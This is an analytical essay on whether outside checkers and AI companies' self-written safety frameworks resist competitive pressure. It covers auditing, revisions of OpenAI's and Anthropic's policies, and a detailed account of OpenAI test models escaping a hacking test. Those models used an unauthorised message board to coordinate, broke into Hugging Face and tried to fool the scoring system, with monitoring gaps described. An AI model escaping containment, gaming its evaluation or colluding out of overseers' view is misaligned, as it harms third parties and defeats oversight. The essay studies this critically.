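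George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%, had earlier trends continued. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report before publication. The previous year's Big Four reports all had the same date, but this time EY's came two months after Deloitte's and KPMG's. Kramer suspects that the board removed some findings after firms objected. He admits this is speculation, since the process is confidential.

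The PCAOB's fines also fell in 2025, dropping by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). But all six firms had already improved in 2024, before the board changed, so a more lenient regulator is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

Better evidence that inspections help comes from foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, because some countries kept PCAOB inspectors out and others let them in. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect reported more problems at their clients than auditors it could not, and that the inspectable auditors' clients manipulated profits less.

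### When client-paid checking works

The main alternative to private checkers is government inspection, but governments often lack the staff or skill to do it. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees is one example. Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because public inspection was failing. Private checkers may also be faster and know more. A financial auditor needs time to learn a large company's books, so assigning a new one at random every year would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

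Reputation can keep a checker honest if the people who rely on its work soon find out whether it was right. Becker and Milbourn contrast bond ratings with stock analysts' forecasts, where Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that competition had good effects. Analysts make short-term predictions, and the investors who use them pay for them indirectly. A bond may take ten or twenty years to mature, so an agency can profit from a generous rating long before anyone can judge it. In Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy seem to have charged more, but false reports were still common.

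Lawsuits help most when victims can trace their losses to the checker. Investors may be able to do this after an accounting fraud, but people harmed by car exhaust usually cannot. The case for letting companies pay their own checkers is therefore stronger when mistakes are discovered quickly and hurt people who can respond than when the harm is delayed or falls on outsiders.

### Features that protect a checker's independence

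The evidence is strongest for the features at the top of this list:

1. Someone other than the client assigns the checker and pays a fixed fee from a common fund, and a third party re-checks a random share of the work. A randomised experiment supports this combination, though only in one Indian state and over two years.
2. Checkers earn more when re-checks confirm their findings. Auditors in Gujarat reported more pollution as soon as a bonus for accuracy began, but the researchers did not test the bonus separately.
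3. A public body inspects the checkers and can fine or ban them. Lamoreaux's comparison of foreign auditors supports this, but the doubts about the 2025 audit inspections suggest that the inspectors need protection from the industry too.
4. The test is hard to manipulate. New York garages with more rivals were more lenient with older cars, but hardly at all with newer ones whose tests were harder to cheat.
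5. The regulator acts on bad results. The plants in Gujarat that faced the harshest penalties cleaned up the most, although nobody varied the penalties to see what difference they made.
6. The people who rely on the result pay for it, or the client cannot shop around for a lenient checker. The evidence from emissions tests and credit ratings points this way, but it is not experimental, and researchers dispute some of it.
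7. Checkers must rotate between clients, sell them no other services, and wait before taking jobs with them. These rules are sensible but have the least support here, and false reports were common in Gujarat despite its three-year limit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose waiting periods for AI auditors, along with a search for other ways to pay them.

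## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments under competition?

Frontier AI companies mostly test their own models against safety rules they wrote themselves, while competing to release the next model quickly. Banks, aircraft makers and drug companies have faced similar pressure under different conditions.

| | Banking | Aviation | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt | Customers, investors, taxpayers | Mostly passengers and crew | Patients | Users, and people who never used the product |
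| Can outsiders measure safety? | Partly, but bad loans take time to fail | Yes, in accidents per flight | Partly, but trials can miss rare harms | Poorly |
| Official approval before sale | For the bank, but seldom for each product | For each type of aircraft | For each drug | Not generally |
| Liability | Large fines and settlements | Large payments to victims and airlines | Large settlements | Untested for catastrophes |
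| Accident data | Millions of loans | Tens of millions of flights a year | Trials and reports of side effects | Few serious accidents and no agreed way to count them |
| Staff awareness | Branch staff often knew before directors did | High in general, but staff missed particular dangers | Some staff suspected problems early | High, and often public |

In most of these respects, AI companies have weaker outside reasons to be careful. Many of the people they could hurt are not customers, no regulator has to approve each model, and nobody can yet compare companies by their accident rates. Staff awareness is the main exception. Barkett and colleagues note that several AI companies are among the most prominent in publicizing the dangers of AI, and that doing so is part of some companies' commercial identity.

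The comparison has weak points. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct problems they do not notice. Their theory is also harder to test in AI, because the normalization of deviance requires an established norm, and AI companies are still writing theirs. An airliner may fly for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models within months, so a good record with one model is weak evidence about the next. Governments also treat AI as a matter of national rivalry, which adds pressure that drug companies seldom face.

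### How a safety framework works

Most safety frameworks consist of if-then rules. For example, a company might set a threshold for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and test each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If the protections aren't ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

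METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped devise this approach in 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described protections for models in use, but only nine said when they would halt a release and only eight when they would halt development.

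Each company writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied, and can change the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail. Staff write a report on the risks of the company's models, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

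The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if a model could dramatically speed up research and the public version of the report omits important information.

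Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing's employees approving parts of the 737 MAX. In one respect AI companies have more freedom than Boeing did, because the FAA wrote the standards Boeing's employees applied. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now add a little outside constraint by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they leave most of the content to the company.

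### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and a new version on April 15, 2025. In the first version, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

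The change from "medium" to "high" is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after precautions, while "high" in the new framework describes what a model can do before precautions are added. OpenAI still promises not to release a "high" model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This loosens the rules, but with conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival's release had really changed the risks, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

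There is some logic to this, because OpenAI prevents less harm by restricting its own model if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected one. But the clause also means that one careless company could lower the standard for its rivals, who know this in advance. OpenAI would itself judge whether it had met the conditions, and a company losing customers to a rival is badly placed to decide that the rival's release has made the company's safeguards less useful.

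In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), Sam Coggins and colleagues analysed what the whole framework requires, encourages, allows or rules out, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that it calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks. It also encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and lets the chief executive release models more dangerous than these.

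This is strong evidence about what the document permits, but not about what OpenAI does, because a company can take precautions that its rules do not guarantee. Another critical reading, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that the new version explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. The new version also covers the risk of misalignment during internal use, when a model the company is using itself pursues aims its developers did not intend. But the commentary concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

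### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

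The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It moved a stronger security standard, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, to its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. These promises resemble the strategy of a firm that will be careful if its rivals are. They don't cover what seems the most likely situation in a close race, where several companies are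 near the frontier and at least one is careless.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with *TIME*. Futurism quotes him as saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also said that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy makes the same argument at more length, saying that if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

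Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons, that governments had acted slowly and that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic therefore adopted the safeguards as a precaution, but had a weak case for persuading others to do the same.

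Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, added that the old rules distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has an interest in defending the company, but his admission is more credible because it is embarrassing. It also matches what happened at Wells Fargo, where a severe penalty for missing a target gave staff a reason to misreport.

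Karnofsky's remedy was to make admitting a risk less damaging for a company. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its progress on them. A company that loses nothing by admitting a danger may well describe it more honestly, but it also has less reason to remove the danger.

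### Was it ever a promise?

Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it broadened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Formally, most of the pledge had been conditional since October 2024. But the clause was in a footnote, many people took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

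Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy its weaker promise but not the new reports. They wanted more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals. They still came to a fairly positive view of the policy, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

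Other critics put more weight on the broken expectation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the revision abandons many commitments and discusses how far it broke promises. Max Tegmark, founder of the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race itself. He told Axios, for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that the companies had stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

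By Kirby's proposed test for institutions that change their purposes, Anthropic does well on procedure but less well on its commitments to others. It had always said the policy could change, and it published the change with its reasons. But people outside the company had relied on a simpler promise than the one in the footnote. The episode also shows why it matters to rank goals clearly in advance. Anthropic's old policy seemed to put safety ahead of keeping up with rivals, but the escape clause allowed the reverse in some cases where the two conflicted.

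### When a company interprets its own rules

Companies can also weaken a rule without changing it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three disputes recorded by the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording of its commitment was "ambiguous", and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside experts, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

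That month Google also updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The company first said that its evaluation of the older model still applied, then said that it had done more tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

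The case against xAI is simpler because its rule set a numerical limit. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

The Midas Project looks for violations, so these cases can't show how often companies follow their rules. They show how hard it is to settle a dispute when the company that wrote a rule also interprets it. A clear numerical limit made xAI's exception easy to see but didn't prevent it. The limit may also have encouraged xAI to aim for a score just below it, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just below the legal maximum, but one score isn't enough to establish that.

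### Cases of holding back

AI companies have also restricted or delayed models at some cost to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with additional safeguards. The restriction brought Anthropic publicity and some grateful customers, but the company also gave up sales of its strongest model.

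OpenAI went further in August and paused parts of its training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. This was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. Its models had attacked Hugging Face and four other services the month before, and it had rated an unreleased model, Astra, as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed on hold after the two weeks. New monitoring and other controls added an average of 20% to the computing needed for some kinds of training.

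OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing when a model reached the critical level, so this is the clearest case of a company applying a costly rule. But the pause came after an attack on other companies, and it was only partial, as smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI said the new controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it is hard to know whether the rating alone would have led to the pause.

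On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security and alignment first and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He presented the delay as voluntary and said that no incident had prompted it.

Six weeks is a large part of a lead measured in months. Amodei says the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The delay would therefore use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

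In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, calls the announcement a step in the right direction but far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. Anthropic's other measures also fall short of what Amodei wants from the industry. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try 14 days.

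Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, and their price rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This counts against the idea that shareholders always force companies to hurry. But rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption also circulated that weekend, and we can't tell from one day's price which news investors were responding to.

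Anthropic also kept to a rule despite serious consequences when, early in 2026, it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, saying that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Axios reports that Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Some customers evidently rewarded the refusal, but the department still found another supplier.

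In the three cases that involved dangerous capabilities, the companies restricted or postponed their work but did not abandon it. That may be the right response if the extra time makes the models safe. These cases are weaker evidence that a company would give up a profitable model it could not make safe.

### What the staff say

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked for help in slowing down. Its 1,171 signatories include Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the signatories' employers.

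The statement warns that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of pacing automated AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to stop.

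Kaplan's signature is consistent with his defence of Anthropic's new policy, since in both he treats slowing down as something companies must do together. Senior staff who think this would presumably welcome a rule that also bound their rivals. But the belief also suits a company that does not want to slow down. Signing a request to the government requires little of the signatories, and it does not show what they would do if the government refused.

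Staff who left have been more critical. Barkett and colleagues cite Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and Leike said it put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Barkett and colleagues see a pattern in several such accounts of standards slipping as successive releases went well. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety and spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day it went public. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months.

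People who resign in protest are not typical of staff, and they often saw only part of what happened. Some also join competitors, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic. Their accounts would be stronger evidence of erosion if people from different teams independently described the same decisions and dates.

Current employees have similar fears. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

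OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic announced the delay to its next model six days later.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show what most of the staff at two large companies believe. But the companies' leaders have publicly expressed similar concerns about speed, so the worry is not confined to a disaffected minority. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that the industry must slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. The disagreement is mainly about whether the leaders will act on these concerns when doing so is expensive.

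### Learning or erosion?

A company that loosens its rules may have learned that they were badly designed, or it may be giving in to pressure. To distinguish the two, Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether revisions follow new safety information or rivals' moves, and how the rules change. They expect learning to qualify or strengthen the thresholds, and pressure to make the language more permissive and entrench any clauses about adjusting to rivals.

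Applying this to the revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic gives a mixed result.

| | OpenAI, April 15, 2025 | Anthropic, February 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | May adjust safeguards after a rival's release | No general pledge to pause; stronger security is only a recommendation |
| Stricter | Covers misalignment during internal use | Regular risk reports, public safety goals |
| Recent safety information | A model was close to helping novices make known biological threats | Tests could not settle whether biological risks were high or low |
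| Recent competition | Strong new models from DeepSeek and Google | New models from OpenAI and Google that month |
| The company's own plans | Released its o3 model the next day | Wanted to change the rules before reaching the higher thresholds |

OpenAI's clause about rivals is the kind of provision we would expect if competition were eroding safety commitments. But OpenAI's finding about biological threats was a good reason to replace a rule that might soon have blocked useful models even if they had strong safeguards. That finding explains the new treatment of high-risk models much better than it explains the clause about rivals.

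Anthropic's own explanation points to competition, so the test favours erosion as the explanation for its change on pausing. But rival releases that month cannot have caused the change, since Karnofsky says he had been pressing for it for about a year. Anthropic also had to disclose more in the new reports than before, and its problem with ambiguous tests was real. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic having both learned something about measurement and given way to competitive pressure.

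Both companies changed their rules as they approached limits that could have become expensive, and the test misses this because it considers only new safety information and rivals' moves. Changing a rule at that point could be sensible, since a company learns most about a rule when it tries to apply it, but the temptation to weaken the rule is also greatest then. A better test would record how close a company was to each threshold when it changed the rule, and whether it ever made a rule stricter when doing so would delay a model it was about to release.

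The timing of revisions alone would also be misleading evidence of competitive pressure. If rivals made an average of two important releases a month, at random times, the chance that at least one fell in the month before any given revision would be about 86% (1 − e⁻²), even if the two were unrelated. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions up to July 2026, including four after version 3.0. At that rate of releases, about seven of the eight would follow a rival's release within a month by chance. Researchers would need a comparison with months without revisions, and the people judging whether each change was looser or stricter should not know its date.

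Two revisions are too few to show whether companies are learning from experience or letting their commitments erode, and companies don't always act as their published rules suggest. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, although critics had found that its framework guaranteed nothing. Nine months after removing its pledge to delay models, Anthropic delayed one. Neither company has yet had to show publicly whether it would extend a pause or delay after a rival released a stronger model. Anthropic may face that choice in January, when it has to decide whether its next model is safe enough to train.

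## What did OpenAI know before its models attacked Hugging Face?

A company's published rules show little about what its staff do when a test goes wrong, but OpenAI has described one such case in unusual detail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble about six weeks earlier.

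### Six weeks of signs

The dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. The "message board" was a place where models left notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Models in training reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw a model using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
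| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by the models knocked out an internal software service | Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of the service, and took it offline |
| July 5–6 | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw they had found | The leaders in charge of the response did not grasp that the message board existed or what it meant |
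| July 7 | OpenAI restarted the hacking tests | |
| July 8–13 | Models reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to stop the tests | Staff connected their models to the attack on July 20 |
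| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | |

OpenAI discovered its own role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because its attacker had used them.

The internal team's observation was the earliest sign and may have mattered most. About two weeks later, on June 11, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model that could still reach the message board. The models that set up a new board on July 8 had trained while the old one was open. If staff had closed the old board in May, the later models might not have learned to use one. But OpenAI believes the behavior came from training in which models worked together, so it might have appeared anyway.

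OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is more critical of the company and says that they "should have".

Both accounts leave out much of what we would need to judge the decisions. OpenAI does not say whom the internal team told in May, why the on-call staff thought the test could continue in June, or who approved the restart in July. It says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs.

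### What employees had told executives

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

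Reporters saw the employees' emails, so the warning is documented, but the claim that nothing changed relies on employees whom the newspaper did not name. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

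Other staff had complained about security for years. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people who said staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board, some of them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme working.

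These complaints were mainly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, not about models escaping from tests. They are some evidence of the company's priorities, but they don't show that anyone foresaw the July attack.

### Lost information, divided responsibility or haste?

The best-documented failure is that information did not reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in late May, and responders found it again on June 27. Eight days later, the leaders handling a more serious incident on the same service did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. NASA's senior officials also did not know about the launch constraint before *Challenger*.

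Someone has to collect the warning signs in one place, because signs that are too weak to justify stopping a test separately can justify it together. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 1% chance that models are escaping from a test, and that a certain kind of odd sign appears in 90% of escapes but also in 30% of ordinary hacking tests. A team that sees one such sign should put the chance of an escape at about 3%, while a team that sees three independent signs should put it at about 21%. If stopping the test is worthwhile only when the chance is above 10%, three teams that have seen one sign each will all let it continue, even though each has judged its own evidence correctly. The real signs were not all this weak, since an intruder with administrator control is much stronger evidence than the sign in this example.

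The evidence for divided responsibility is less direct. OpenAI writes that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. It also promises to make clear who may pause a test and who may approve a restart, which suggests, but does not show, that this was unclear in June and July. We also do not know whether anyone stayed silent because they expected a colleague to speak, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

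Work either continued or soon resumed after each of three signs, but the normalization of deviance may not explain this case. The theory applies only to people who know about the earlier breaches, and the leaders who responded on July 5 seem not to have known about the message board. Staff may have grown used to milder misbehaviour, since models often cheat on their tasks in training, but this is also an inference, and there is little evidence that it affected their decisions.

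If the newspaper's account is right, there is good evidence that OpenAI was generally under schedule pressure. The executives' reported answer clearly put the release date ahead of extra monitoring. OpenAI's first public statement about the incident also acknowledged that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Safety and speed were competing for the same resources, and rewarding output reduces care when they do.

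It is harder to show that this pressure contributed to the attack. OpenAI had monitors reading models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved them after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The gap in monitoring matches the two employees' complaint, but the published accounts do not establish that their emails were about these tests.

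A release deadline also doesn't explain the restart on July 7 well. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Haste may therefore have affected how much monitoring OpenAI built beforehand more than it affected the decision to resume testing.

### Was the behaviour too new to recognise?

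Perhaps the staff acted reasonably and the signs were too strange to interpret. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" when it first disclosed it. In a hacking test, models are supposed to break into things, and OpenAI turns off some safeguards to find out how well they can do it, so some suspicious activity is normal. 杨 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes. That suggests other companies also underestimated their models, though they face similar competitive pressure.

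Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer. OpenAI's timeline lists the alerts that turned out to matter, but not how many similar ones were harmless. If on-call staff had looked into a hundred harmless alerts from hacking tests that month, their advice on June 27 would seem more sensible than if they had looked into only two or three.

Novelty does not explain everything. Ten years earlier, OpenAI had published work on models that cheat to get a higher score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that several researchers told them the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Those researchers may have learned this only after the attack. But the responders on June 27 did recognise the message board, though they may have misjudged how dangerous it was, and their findings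 did not reach the leaders who needed them on July 5.

OpenAI runs these tests because it doesn't know what a new model can do, so it should expect surprises and plan for them. Novelty is a good explanation for the lack of action in late May, when nothing like this had happened before, but a weaker one for June 27. It is weakest for the restart on July 7, two days after staff found an intruder in control of one of the company's own systems. Staff had fixed the flaw they knew about but had not worked out what the models had been doing with the service or whether the models would try again.

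### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the models had behaved. They spent six days at its offices, in three visits between July 29 and August 16.

OpenAI chose the period they would cover, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions. All seven were about the models and the test: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed.

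These terms left out most of what this section covers. The internal team's observation in May came before the period began. The June 27 alert and the July 7 restart fell within it, but none of the questions covered why staff acted as they did. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. Public information about who knew what therefore comes mostly from OpenAI and journalists' sources. Proposals for independent investigation of AI incidents are meant to fill this gap.

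OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the terms. The investigators were free to say whether it had removed anything important, and they said it had not, except where they noted otherwise. They could not run the main model or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was one of the models in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that they could not rule out that it misled them.

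The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this worry affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but that they stand by their conclusions. The auditors in Gujarat had a stronger version of the same problem because they needed the factories' fees.

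Even so, the inquiry was more than a formality. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI's statement in July that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They concluded that the models were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system.

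### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Under its new rules, OpenAI expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders are therefore expected to stop if they are in doubt, whereas before the *Challenger* launch the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe. The rule might have stopped the test on June 27, depending on whether the alert would have counted as severe.

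OpenAI also extended its monitoring and now requires it for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying, and is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. It is also building tools that would let responders halt every test of a given type at once.

OpenAI also said in its technical report that it would define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who decides about pausing work, isolating systems, telling affected companies and approving a restart. In August these changes were partly plans, so it is too early to know how well they work. A rule about who may approve a restart will be most useful if that person also receives the earlier warnings, which the leaders in July apparently did not receive.

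OpenAI also gave up some speed. It paused parts of its training and, according to one of AsiaOne's anonymous sources, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. If that is accurate, it is better evidence of changed priorities than a new written procedure, because those engineers would otherwise have worked on products.

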